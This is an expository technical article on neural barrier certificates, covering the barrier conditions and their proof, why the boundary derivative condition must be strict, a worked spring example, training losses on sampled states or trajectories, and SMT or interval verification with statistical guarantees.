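# Neural barrier certificates: training on sampled trajectories, checking by SMT solver or interval analysis, and the limits of the counterexample loop

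## What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system safe. It assigns a number to every state of the system, and the sign of that number splits the states into two regions, one containing every state the system can start from and the other containing every state it must never enter. A condition on the function's rate of change rules out any crossing from the first region into the second. The idea comes from control theory and formal verification, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) lists uses in robotics, unmanned aircraft and quantum systems. A neural barrier certificate is a barrier certificate written as a neural network. Training can produce a plausible network, but it uses only finitely many states, so a separate program has to check the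 network over all states.

### Trajectories, and what simulation leaves open

The system obeys an ordinary differential equation, ẋ = f(x). The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and velocities; ẋ is its rate of change over time; and f, the vector field, gives the direction and speed of motion at each state. A trajectory is the path x(t) the state follows from a given starting point. The safety problem also specifies a state space X in which the model applies, an initial set X₀ from which the system may start, and an unsafe set Xᵤ. The system is safe if no trajectory that starts in X₀ and stays in X reaches Xᵤ.

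A simulation follows one starting point for a limited time, but safety is a claim about every point in X₀, normally infinitely many, over the whole future. For example, the one-dimensional system ẋ = x with initial set [−1, 0.001] and unsafe set x ≥ 1 is unsafe, because any trajectory that starts above zero grows until it reaches 1. Trajectories that start at or below zero never rise above it. The unsafe starting points make up about a thousandth of the initial set, so a hundred random simulations miss all of them roughly nine times in ten. A simulation that does start above zero must still run for at least 6.9 units of time to reach the unsafe set.

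Prajna pointed out in a doctoral thesis that nobody can test all the behaviours of a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps, and that simulation alone may fail to uncover the bad ones (Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*). Kranzlmüller and colleagues note that the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so more computing power is of limited help. With ten starting values per variable, a system with two variables needs a hundred runs and one with six needs a million.

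One alternative is reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. A barrier certificate avoids that computation. But as Ratschan (2018) points out in *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, safety verification is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is safe.

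### The barrier conditions and their proof

In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed to replace the reachable set with a single function B from states to real numbers. The rate at which B changes along a trajectory is its Lie derivative,

Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x),

where the gradient ∇B is the list of partial derivatives of B. Computing Ḃ at a state takes only B and f. Nobody has to solve the differential equation, and this is where the method gets its power. A continuously differentiable B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

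1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ.
3. Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x in X with B(x) = 0.

To prove that these conditions imply safety, suppose some trajectory in X starts in X₀ and reaches Xᵤ at time T, and let b(t) = B(x(t)). Condition 1 gives b(0) ≤ 0, and condition 2 gives b(T) > 0. Let s be the last time for which b ≤ 0 on all of [0, s]. Then b takes positive values arbitrarily soon after s, and b(s) = 0 by continuity. Condition 3 gives ḃ(s) < 0, so b is negative throughout some short interval after s. This is a contradiction, so no such trajectory exists.

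The argument covers every starting point in X₀ and all future time, yet each condition concerns one state at a time. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions in a similar way to prove that a system settles to an equilibrium. Condition 3 applies only on the boundary B = 0; elsewhere B may rise or fall. The proof is about the equation ẋ = f(x), so how well it holds for the real machine depends on how accurately the equation models it. The proof also applies to a trajectory only while the trajectory stays inside X.

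### Why the last inequality must be strict

The condition Ḃ < 0 in condition 3 cannot safely be relaxed to Ḃ ≤ 0, though the change looks harmless. The relaxed version appears in the first theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie and in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020), which set the pattern for much of the work on neural certificates.

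A one-dimensional example shows that the relaxed conditions do not guarantee safety. Let ẋ = 1, with initial set [−2, −1] and unsafe set [1, 2]. The system is unsafe because the trajectory from −1 reaches 1 after two units of time. Yet B(x) = x³ satisfies all the relaxed conditions. It is at most −1 on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative is Ḃ = 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. Along the trajectory from −1, B equals (t − 1)³, which has zero derivative at t = 1 but is positive immediately afterward. The error in the 2004 proof is the step from Ḃ ≤ 0 on the boundary to the claim that B cannot become positive.

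The problem comes from the choice of function. B = x has the same sign as x³ everywhere, so it describes the same region, but its Lie derivative is 1, which violates Ḃ ≤ 0 and exposes the crossing. Cubing x makes the function flat where the trajectory crosses. Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015) explain in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* that wherever the gradient vanishes, the Lie derivative is zero for any vector field, so it carries no information about the motion. They discuss the resulting unsoundness for sets of the form h = 0 rather than for barrier certificates, but the cause is the same. They also record a repair from earlier work, which in the present notation keeps Ḃ ≤ 0 and also requires ∇B ≠ 0 wherever B = 0. The strict condition Ḃ < 0 does not need this addition because it already forces the gradient to be nonzero.

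The verifier of Peruffo and colleagues searches for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0. No such state exists for x³ in the example, so the verifier would declare this invalid function proved. Their networks may contain neurons that cube their input, so a function like x³ is not unusual for them. Their training pushes Ḃ below zero near the boundary, so a flat spot exactly there would arise only by accident, but a proof should cover that case too. Searching for Ḃ ≥ 0 instead of Ḃ > 0 fixes the problem and takes almost no extra work.

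Other authors state the condition as a strict inequality. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) calls this version a "strict barrier certificate", and Kranzlmüller and colleagues use the same three conditions. Ratschan (2017) also uses them, with the signs reversed, in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*. He credits the definition to Prajna and Jadbabaie, although their own theorem uses a non-strict inequality.

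A non-strict inequality is enough when it holds on the whole state space. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, require Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere in X. Then B never increases along any trajectory, so a value that starts at or below zero stays there, which completes the proof. Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues (2018), in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, place this in a family of conditions of the form Ḃ ≤ ω(B), where ω is a function of one variable. Each condition works by comparison with the one-dimensional equation ḃ = ω(b), because B(x(t)) never exceeds the solution with the same starting value. For example, ω(b) = λb with constant λ gives B(x(t)) ≤ B(x(0))·e^(λt), so B cannot become positive if B(x(0)) ≤ 0.

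The comparison needs ω to be locally Lipschitz, meaning its steepness stays bounded near each point. For example, B(x) = x³ satisfies Ḃ = ω(B) along ẋ = 1, with ω(B) = 3|B|^(2/3). This ω becomes infinitely steep at B = 0, so the comparison fails there, and the trajectory crosses from negative to positive B.

### A running example

A weight on a spring with friction gives a system small enough to check by hand. Let x now stand for the position of the weight and y for its velocity, so that the state is the pair (x, y) and

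ẋ = y,  ẏ = −x − y.

The state space is the square [−2, 2]², the initial set is the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin, and the unsafe set is the strip x ≥ 1.5.

The energy of the spring suggests first trying B = x² + y² − 1, which is zero on the unit circle. This function is at most −0.75 on the initial disc and at least 1.25 on the unsafe strip. Its Lie derivative is Ḃ = 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y², which reflects the energy lost to friction. At the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on the circle, the weight is momentarily at rest and loses no energy, so Ḃ = 0 and condition 3, which is strict, fails. Each point is a counterexample, a state at which a proposed function breaks a barrier condition, but neither shows that the system is unsafe. The region inside the circle is still usable, because the gradient of B is nonzero on the circle, so the repaired non-strict rule applies and no trajectory leaves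 the region.

Tilting the circle into an ellipse removes the problem. Let

B = x² + xy + y² − 1.

Its gradient is (2x + y, x + 2y), and so

Ḃ = (2x + y)·y + (x + 2y)·(−x − y) = −(x² + xy + y²).

On the boundary, x² + xy + y² = 1, so Ḃ = −1 at every point. On the initial disc, x² + xy + y² is at most 1.5 · 0.25 = 0.375, so B ≤ −0.625. On the unsafe strip, it is at least 0.75 · 1.5² = 1.6875, so B ≥ 0.6875. All three conditions therefore hold with a margin, which is the amount by which a condition exceeds the bare minimum. The ellipse also lies entirely inside the square, so no trajectory from the initial disc can leave the state space and re-enter it.

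The certificate is not unique, since replacing the constant 1 with any number from 0.375 up to, but not including, 1.6875 gives another valid one. It is also cautious. Along every trajectory, x² + xy + y² shrinks like e^(−t), which keeps x below about 0.71 for every start in the disc, far from the strip at 1.5.

The same function is a small neural network. A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add a constant vector, with activation functions that act on each entry separately. Completing the square gives

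B = (x + y/2)² + (√3·y/2)² − 1.

One neuron computes x + y/2, a second computes √3·y/2, the activation function squares both, and the output layer adds the results and subtracts 1. A network with these weights is a valid neural barrier certificate, but most other weights give functions that fail the conditions. A trained network is only a candidate until someone proves that it meets them.

With the circle and the cubic function as test cases, the versions of condition 3 compare as follows.

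| Condition on Ḃ | B = x³ with ẋ = 1 (unsafe system) | B = x² + y² − 1 in the running example (safe system) |
|---|---|---|
| Ḃ < 0 where B = 0 | fails | fails |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0 | holds, wrongly | holds |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 and ∇B ≠ 0 where B = 0 | fails | holds |
| Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere | fails | holds |
| Ḃ ≤ λB everywhere, for a fixed λ | fails for every λ | holds with λ = 0 |

### How certificates were found before networks

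A person can guess an ellipse for a spring. For larger systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed computing B, assuming that f is a polynomial and that polynomial inequalities describe the sets. Their method fixes a degree and writes B as a sum of monomials with unknown coefficients. Each barrier condition then requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some set. Testing a polynomial for nonnegativity is NP-hard, so the method requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, a stronger condition for which a computer can find solutions efficiently. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals ZᵀQZ, where Z is a vector of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, searches for such matrices.

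For the unsafe strip of the running example the result could look like this:

x² + xy + y² − 1 = 2.25·(x − 1.5) + 0.75·(x − 1.5)² + (y + x/2)² + 0.6875.

Where x ≥ 1.5, the first term is nonnegative, and the squares are nonnegative everywhere, so B is at least 0.6875. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out. The solver has to find the multiplier 2.25, the squares and the coefficients of B at the same time.

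Condition 3 fits this scheme badly because the boundary B = 0 moves whenever the coefficients of B change, and the set of functions that satisfy the condition is not convex. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore first solve the version with Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere, for which any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate. From that solution, they search iteratively for a less restrictive one. With the degrees fixed, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

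Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers, so a polynomial that is a sum of squares only up to rounding may slightly violate a barrier condition. *Pegasus* (2020), a paper on a tool that searches automatically for regions no trajectory leaves, reports that certificates computed this way often suffer from numerical inaccuracies. Panja and Platzer (2025) show that the problem persists in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, which gives an example of an invalid certificate from a semidefinite solver. They add that such a result needs an independent exact check before it can be trusted, and that this check may run out of time. Their remedy is to compute the certificate and an algebraic proof of its validity in one program. Work on polynomial methods thus continues alongside work on neural ones.

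Neural networks seemed to offer a way around several of these restrictions. Sum-of-squares methods can handle sines and exponentials in f only if someone first rewrites or approximates the system, whereas a learner only has to evaluate f at sample points. The user also does not have to choose a polynomial template in advance. According to Peruffo and colleagues, template-based sum-of-squares methods could not produce certificates for several of their benchmark systems. However, most of their own networks have polynomial activations and therefore compute polynomials too. Those networks still differ from sum-of-squares methods in that they are found by gradient-based training on samples instead of a convex program, and are then checked exactly instead of relying on the optimiser to be correct.

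### The learner and the verifier

Checking a given function is much easier than finding one. Ratschan, who computes certificates from simulations, points out that a direct search for k coefficients over n state variables leads to a formula with n + k variables, of the form "there exist coefficients such that for all states…". Once the coefficients are fixed, only the "for all states" part remains. A general quadratic B for the spring has six coefficients and two state variables, so the search involves eight variables and the check involves two.

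Neural methods exploit this gap by splitting the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network on a finite set of sampled states, with a loss function that penalises violations of the barrier conditions at those samples. The verifier then searches for a violation anywhere in X. It may use an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution, or interval analysis, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers so that the result is guaranteed to contain every possible value. If the verifier proves that no violation exists, the candidate is a barrier certificate and the system is safe. If it finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains the network again. This loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), runs until a proof succeeds or time runs out. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification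 and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same division of labour for properties beyond safety, such as whether a program terminates.

The guarantee depends only on the verifier, so the learner does not need to be reliable. A method is sound if it never accepts an invalid certificate. The loop is sound if its verifier is sound and checks the right conditions, and the x³ example shows why the second requirement matters. A method is complete if it always finds a certificate when one exists. Peruffo and colleagues claim soundness for their loop but explicitly do not claim completeness, since the loop may never end with a solution. Some safe systems also have no barrier certificate, as Ratschan notes.

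Claims about neural barrier certificates rest on evidence of different strengths. A sampled trajectory can refute a candidate certificate, and one that runs from the initial set into the unsafe set proves the system unsafe, but no number of safe trajectories proves anything about the rest. Statistical bounds turn samples into a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, which may be the best available when the dynamics f are unknown. An exhaustive machine check covers every state of a known model, but it tests only one candidate at a time, and a failed check leaves open whether a better candidate exists. Theorems establish when a certificate exists and when the counterexample loop must terminate. Experiments show how often, how fast and in how many dimensions the loop succeeds on the systems researchers have tried.

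## Training a candidate on sampled trajectories

The three conditions apply to infinitely many states, but the learner's loss combines them into one number computed from a finite list of states. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces this number. Abate calls such a loss "quite intuitive", which is fair for the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets. The condition on Ḃ is harder to handle because, as with sums of squares, the boundary B = 0 moves whenever B changes.

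### From conditions to penalties

Peruffo and colleagues start from a loss L = L₀ + Lᵤ + L_d, with one term per condition. With N samples in total, the terms are

L₀ = (1/N) Σ max{τ₀, B(s)} over the samples s in X₀,

Lᵤ = (1/N) Σ max{τᵤ, −B(s)} over the samples s in Xᵤ,

L_d = (1/N) Σ max{τ_d, Ḃ(s)} over the samples s with B(s) = 0.

Gradient descent reduces L₀ by lowering B on the initial samples, Lᵤ by raising B on the unsafe samples, and L_d by lowering Ḃ on the boundary. Only L_d involves the dynamics. Computing it requires the gradient ∇B(s), which is found layer by layer with the chain rule. The data are isolated states, each with its rate of change f(s).

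Peruffo and colleagues add the offsets τ₀, τᵤ and τ_d for numerical stability and set them to 0.1. With the signs as printed, the offsets loosen the conditions. L₀ becomes constant once B drops below 0.1, although condition 1 requires B ≤ 0. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues use the opposite sign in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020), which they describe as the first work to represent barrier certificates as neural networks. Their penalty for an initial sample is max(0, B(s) + τ), which vanishes only when B(s) ≤ −τ. A positive τ then creates a margin at the sample, and because B is continuous, the condition also holds in some neighbourhood of it. Zhao and colleagues train first with these tolerances at or near zero, then raise them and continue from the learned weights. The larger margins helped their candidates pass the formal check.

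Once a penalty is constant, its gradient is zero and training no longer improves that sample. Peruffo and colleagues found that training then often returned candidates with values barely past the threshold, which the verifier refuted easily. They therefore added a small reward for going further:

L₀ = (1/N) Σ [ReLU(B(s) − τ₀) − α·satReLU(τ₀ − B(s))].

Here ReLU(z) = max(0, z), satReLU is the same function with a cap on its value, and α is 10⁻⁴. Lᵤ changes the same way. A unit of violation outweighs thousands of units of reward, so training first corrects the samples that violate their conditions. The cap keeps training from lowering the loss indefinitely by driving B down on the initial set while the other terms stay high.

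### The belt around the boundary

The set B = 0 is typically a curve in the plane or a surface in three dimensions. It has measure zero (no area or volume), so a randomly drawn state almost never lies on it and the sum in L_d is empty. Peruffo et al. and Zhao et al. therefore widen the boundary to a belt, the states with |B(s)| ≤ β, and evaluate Ḃ at the samples there. This requirement is stricter than condition 3, but on a closed and bounded state space, a continuous Ḃ that is negative on the whole boundary is also negative throughout a narrow enough belt.

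But a narrow belt catches few samples. Consider the spring from the previous section, with ẋ = y and ẏ = −x − y, and the candidate

B = x² + 1.2y² − 1.

This function is at most −0.7 on the initial disc and at least 1.25 on the unsafe strip, so conditions 1 and 2 hold at every state, sampled or not. Its Lie derivative is

Ḃ = 2xy + 2.4y(−x − y) = −y(0.4x + 2.4y).

Ḃ is positive when y lies between 0 and −x/6. This region forms two wedges, one for negative x and one for positive x, and both cross the boundary, so the candidate is invalid. The violation is small, since Ḃ reaches at most about 0.017 on the boundary, near (0.996, −0.082) and (−0.996, 0.082).

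To find how much of the belt |B| ≤ 0.1 is bad, stretch the y-axis by a factor of √1.2. The ellipse becomes a circle, the belt becomes a ring, and the bad part becomes two opposite slices of the ring, each spanning arctan(√1.2/6) ≈ 0.181 radians. Together they make up about 5.75% of the belt. The belt has an area of 0.574 and the square has an area of 16. Of 500 uniform samples on the square, then, about 18 fall in the belt and on average only one falls in its bad part. The probability that none does is

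(1 − 0.0575 · 0.574/16)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So in more than a third of all draws, the samples contain no evidence against this candidate. If the loss includes a margin and penalises every belt sample with Ḃ > −0.1, the penalised region covers about 15% of the belt, and the probability that no sample lands in it falls to about 0.06.

### How training can empty the belt

Training can remove the penalty on a belt sample by making Ḃ negative there. It can also move the sample out of the belt by pushing B away from zero at that point, which does not help establish safety. Peruffo and colleagues found that training could produce candidates with no samples in the belt, whatever value of β they chose.

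Rescaling a candidate can be enough to leave the derivative term without any samples. Multiplying the flawed candidate by 100 preserves its signs, its boundary and its flaw, but the belt |B| ≤ 0.1 now contains only the states with |x² + 1.2y² − 1| ≤ 0.001, a hundredth of the earlier area. With probability 0.84, all 500 samples miss the belt, and the derivative term then can't detect a violation, whatever the vector field is.

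The remedy of Peruffo and colleagues is to replace the penalty with a reward:

L_d = −(1/N) Σ satReLU(τ_d − Ḃ(s)) over the samples s in the belt.

Each belt sample with a negative Ḃ now lowers the loss, while an empty belt does not, so training tends to bring samples into the belt. But a belt sample with Ḃ ≥ 0 no longer incurs a penalty, and at worst it fails to lower the loss. With τ_d = 0.1 and the sign as printed, such a sample even lowers the loss by a smaller amount until Ḃ reaches 0.1, well above the worst violation on the flawed candidate's boundary.

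They also make the belt asymmetric, with −β₁ ≤ B ≤ β₂ and β₂ larger than β₁. Their experiments use β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = ∞, so the belt covers everything outside the boundary and a thin strip inside it. For the flawed candidate, about 16 of 500 uniform samples would then have a positive Ḃ, compared with one in the narrow belt. The wider belt makes flaws much easier to detect, but it also pushes training toward functions that decrease across most of the state space, which condition 3 does not require.

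Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give a more general loss. It averages m(B) over the initial samples and m(−B) over the unsafe ones, and adds the sum of m(Ḃ) over the samples with |B| ≤ ε, divided by the total number of state-space samples. For the increasing function m, they suggest either a leaky ReLU or softplus, m(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). The leaky ReLU is slightly negative for satisfied samples, so having them in the belt still lowers the loss. Softplus is smooth and positive everywhere, so even a belt sample with a strongly negative Ḃ adds a little to the loss, and emptying the belt again lowers it. Nothing in the formula prevents this, so a user who picks softplus should count the samples in the belt.

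### Which activation functions

Ḃ contains the gradient of B, so a learner that uses it needs a differentiable network. This excludes the ordinary ReLU activation, which is not differentiable at zero. Peruffo and colleagues build polynomial activations by dividing a hidden layer into γ groups of neurons and raising the output of the j-th group to the power j. With γ = 3, some neurons are linear, some square their input and some cube it. The resulting polynomial suits the solver that checks it, but its degree grows quickly with depth. Peruffo and colleagues give the degree of a k-layer network as kγ, but composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, so the degree can reach γᵏ, which is nine for two cubic layers. They keep the degree down by placing linear layers between the polynomial ones.

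Peruffo and colleagues also try tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, as an alternative activation. Networks with tanh activations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and they use one for a benchmark whose initial and unsafe sets have irregular, non-convex shapes. A tanh network is not a polynomial, so fewer solvers can check it.

Zhao and colleagues designed an activation for the purpose, which they call Bent ReLU:

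a(z) = z/2 + √(z²/4 + ε), with ε = 0.0001.

The activation a(z) = z/2 + √(z²/4 + ε) follows ReLU closely but rounds off the corner, with a(0) = 0.01. A verifier can avoid the square root by treating a(z) as the positive solution of the polynomial equation (a − z/2)² = z²/4 + ε. The curve is nearly piecewise linear, so a few straight pieces also enclose it tightly.

Later researchers returned to plain ReLU and handled the corners separately. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, and *SEEV* (2024) reports that verification takes more computation as the boundary passes through more of them. To reduce that computation, its training loss includes, alongside the barrier conditions, a term that pushes neighbouring parts of the boundary to share the same pattern of active neurons.

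### Where to put the samples

Zhao and colleagues sample on a dense regular grid. For two-dimensional systems they use 256 points per axis, or 65,536 in all, and for a three-dimensional system they use 128 per axis, or about 2.1 million. They lay separate grids over the initial and unsafe sets and train on small blocks of neighbouring points so that one update can reshape the boundary locally.

Even a dense grid has gaps, and a steep network can have a belt narrow enough to fit inside them. Zhao and colleagues call the result a false barrier. Their countermeasure is to limit the gradient. Suppose the grid spacing is δ in n dimensions and a boundary point lies in some grid cell. Each corner of the cell is at most √n·δ away, so to first order |B| at the corner is at most ‖∇B‖·√n·δ. If

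‖∇B‖ ≤ τ_B/(√n·δ),

where τ_B is the half-width of the belt in terms of B, then the corners should lie in the belt and the loss sees them. When the gradient exceeds the limit, the algorithm shrinks the weights and biases, which scales B down almost uniformly and changes its sign pattern little. In practice they relax the limit. In their running example the formula gives 1.6 for one axis and 3.0 for the other, and they allow 6.

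For the flawed candidate, the gradient on the boundary is at most 2.2, so a belt of half-width 0.1 needs a grid spacing of about 0.032, or some 16,000 points, which is fine enough to put points in the bad part of the belt. A coarse grid can do worse than random sampling. A 22 by 22 grid that includes the corners of the square has 484 points, close to the 500 random ones. Twelve of them lie in the belt, all with Ḃ below −0.38. The nearest points in the bad wedges, (1.048, −0.095) and its mirror image, have B ≈ 0.108 and lie just outside the belt. On this grid the loss of Zhao and colleagues is exactly zero for the flawed candidate, even with a tolerance of 0.1 in every term.

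Peruffo and colleagues start with 500 or 1,000 random samples. On the three-dimensional benchmark, that is about 0.02% of the number of points in the grid used by Zhao and colleagues. The initial sample can be this small because the verifier later adds states where the candidate fails.

Current practice also trains in stages. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) covers a variant of barrier functions that engineers use to select control inputs. The network first learns to separate safe from unsafe samples, and only then does training add the condition on how B changes. Training periodically adds batches of new samples and puts an extra penalty on the unsafe samples that the network misjudges most. The paper calls learning a candidate "inherently challenging and somewhat heuristic", which fairly describes this whole family of losses.

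### Pieces of trajectory

The losses so far need f(s) at each sample. Simulators and measuring instruments often provide something else, a pair (s, s′) in which the system starts at s and later arrives at s′. Ratschan builds candidates from such pairs, which he calls simulation segments. For every segment he requires

B(s) > 0 or B(s′) < 0.

This follows from the barrier conditions. Suppose B satisfies them and the system moves from s to s′ in positive time without leaving X. If B(s) > 0, the requirement holds. If B(s) ≤ 0, the argument from the previous section shows that B never becomes positive on the way, so B(s′) ≤ 0. B(s′) cannot equal 0 either, because condition 3 would then make B fall through zero at s′, and B would have to be positive just before. Hence B(s′) < 0. Every valid certificate therefore meets the requirement. Testing the requirement takes only the values of B at s and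 s′, without a formula for f or a derivative.

Ratschan turned to segments because isolated states do not constrain the boundary. Any function that is nonzero at every sampled state trivially satisfies condition 3 on the samples. This is the empty belt problem again, with a belt of zero width. A segment avoids it by constraining the signs of B at both ends, which gives information about the boundary even when neither end is near it.

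Ratschan's candidates are polynomials rather than networks. The user chooses the monomials, and the algorithm looks for coefficients that satisfy all the sampled constraints with as much slack as possible. Each inequality is linear in the coefficients, but the "or" in the constraints makes the search non-convex. Doubling every coefficient would double the slack without improving the candidate, so a given margin means little unless the scale of B is fixed. Ratschan therefore bounds the coefficients and normalises each inequality. Zhao and colleagues bound the gradient of a network for a related reason.

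The segment constraint can miss flaws that let trajectories cross the boundary by only a small margin, as with the flawed candidate. Starting from (0.9995, 0), where B ≈ −0.001, the spring reaches (0.984, −0.164) after 0.18 units of time, where B ≈ +0.001, so this segment refutes the candidate. But x² + 1.2y² never rises by more than about 0.2% along any trajectory, so a segment can cross outward only if it starts very close to the boundary. Fewer than one in 2,500 uniformly drawn starting points is close enough. Segments work well for flaws that let trajectories cross by a wide margin, but samples of Ḃ in a belt are better at catching shallow ones.

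In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) used simulation-guided candidates for a system that also contains a neural network. The network steers a simple car model along a path, and the certificate is a quadratic function W minus a constant ℓ. They simulated the system from random initial states and required W to be positive and to decrease along the recorded traces. For the spring, with W = ax² + bxy + cy², the decrease condition gives one linear inequality in a, b and c for each pair of successive states, so a linear program can find the coefficients. They chose ℓ afterward so that the region W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and avoids the unsafe set.

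This method requires W to decrease along the whole trace, so it needs no belt and can find a flaw far from the boundary. With W = x² + 1.2y², every trajectory of the spring passes through a bad wedge, where W rises slightly, at least once every four units of time. A single trace of that length, sampled every 0.05 units, would rule this W out. However, the stronger requirement also excludes barrier certificates that decrease only at the boundary.

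Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, bring trajectory data to neural candidates. In place of Ḃ, their loss uses the finite difference

[B(x(tₖ)) − B(x(tₖ₋₁))]/(tₖ − tₖ₋₁)

between recorded times, and it takes the largest such value on each trajectory. Their certificates cover only a finite horizon T. B may increase along a trajectory, provided its rate stays below (inf B on Xᵤ − sup B on X₀)/T, which is too slow for it to reach an unsafe value in time. By this standard the flawed candidate is a good one. Along trajectories from the initial disc, B never rises faster than about 0.005 per unit of time, and the limit is 1.95/T, so the function proves safety up to a horizon of about 390. The initial and unsafe sets still need dense samples, but these require no knowledge of the dynamics. The authors also derive statistical guarantees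 for new trajectories.

Sampled trajectories can also be used to build a model of the system first. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) builds a model of a discrete-time system from a single sufficiently varied trajectory, then uses the solver to check the network against that model.

### When the loss reaches zero

When a loss consists only of penalties, like that of Zhao and colleagues, a value of zero means that every sampled state satisfies its condition with the chosen tolerance. It does not show whether the states in between do, as the grid of 484 points illustrates. If the loss includes a reward term or softplus, zero has no special meaning.

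Zhao and colleagues prove that a network is a barrier certificate if its loss is zero on every finite set of samples. Those sets include each single state, so meeting this condition amounts to checking the whole state space. Training achieves zero loss on only one set. The researchers treat zero loss on a well-chosen set as making a valid certificate likely, and they run a formal check afterward. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses similar soft penalties to train barriers for random systems and states that the result is "not necessarily a valid certificate".

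A positive loss does not prove a candidate invalid either. The function 0.05·(x² + xy + y² − 1) is a valid certificate for the spring, since it is a scaled copy of the one in the previous section. On its boundary Ḃ is −0.05, so a loss with a tolerance of 0.1 penalises it for decreasing too slowly.

A proof from finitely many evaluations requires a way to extend the result from the sampled states to all the others. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do this by evaluating the loss on whole sets of states instead of points. Another way is to assume that the system has a certain structure. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) consider discrete-time systems that are monotone, meaning that raising any entry of the state never lowers any entry of the next state. They train a network that is also monotone, so its output never falls when an input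 rises.

If the dynamics and the network B are both monotone, the state space can be covered with boxes and the loss evaluated only at their corners. B is largest at the upper corner of each box and smallest at the lower corner. If B is low enough at the upper corners of the initial boxes and high enough at the lower corners of the unsafe boxes, it is therefore low enough or high enough throughout those boxes. The loss also checks that whenever B is at most a threshold δ at a box's lower corner, it is at most δ at the successor of the upper corner. Any state in the box with B ≤ δ then has a successor with B ≤ δ, because that successor lies below the successor of the upper corner. Zero loss at the corners therefore proves safety, and 13,666 samples were enough to certify an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables.

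Alavi and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach zero loss, and they refine the boxes when it does not. The theorem does not cover the spring in its original coordinates, because a larger displacement pulls the weight back harder and so lowers its velocity a moment later.

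## What trajectories establish when the equations are unknown

An exhaustive check of condition 3 needs a formula for Ḃ, which contains f. Engineers who have a machine or a simulator but no equations can only record a finite number of trajectories. There are two main ways to get a guarantee from these recordings. One treats them as a random sample and bounds the probability that the next trajectory violates the certificate. The other assumes that f has a known form with unknown coefficients, computes the coefficients from a single recording, and gives the resulting formula to a solver.

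### A bound on the next trajectory

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) consider discrete-time systems whose map f from each state to the next is unknown. They draw N starting states independently from a fixed probability distribution on X₀ and record each trajectory for T steps. The network B must meet the finite-horizon conditions from the previous section, with the limit on its rate of increase applied to each step.

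Their theorem bounds two probabilities. The risk ε is an upper bound on the probability that B breaks its conditions on a new trajectory from the same distribution. That bound can fail if the N training trajectories happen to be unrepresentative, and β limits the probability of this. The user chooses N and β in advance, but ε is known only after training because it depends on how many trajectories the result relied on.

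To measure this reliance, Rickard and colleagues use a compression set, a subset of the training trajectories from which the same algorithm would have produced the same network. If 15 trajectories out of 1000 determine the network, the other 985 act much like test data that the network has passed. A symmetry argument gives a rough estimate of how often a new trajectory will violate the network's conditions. Among N + 1 independent trajectories, each is equally likely to be the last one drawn, so the last one belongs to a compression set of size c with probability c/(N + 1). If it does not belong, training on the other N trajectories gives the same network, and that network satisfies its conditions on the last trajectory.

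This argument covers only the average case. Campi and Garatti proved the high-confidence version in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023). Their proof requires a property called preference, which means that if a subset fails to reproduce the result on some data set, it must still fail when more data arrive. For N = 1000 and β = 10⁻⁵, the formula that Rickard and colleagues take from this work gives ε ≈ 0.015 for an empty compression set, 0.020 for two trajectories, 0.036 for ten and 0.045 for fifteen. With an empty compression set, lowering β from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ only doubles ε.

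Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, proved that the risk is at most c/N plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√N, where c also counts any training trajectories outside the compression set on which the result fails. They also showed that no valid bound of this kind can omit the term c/N.

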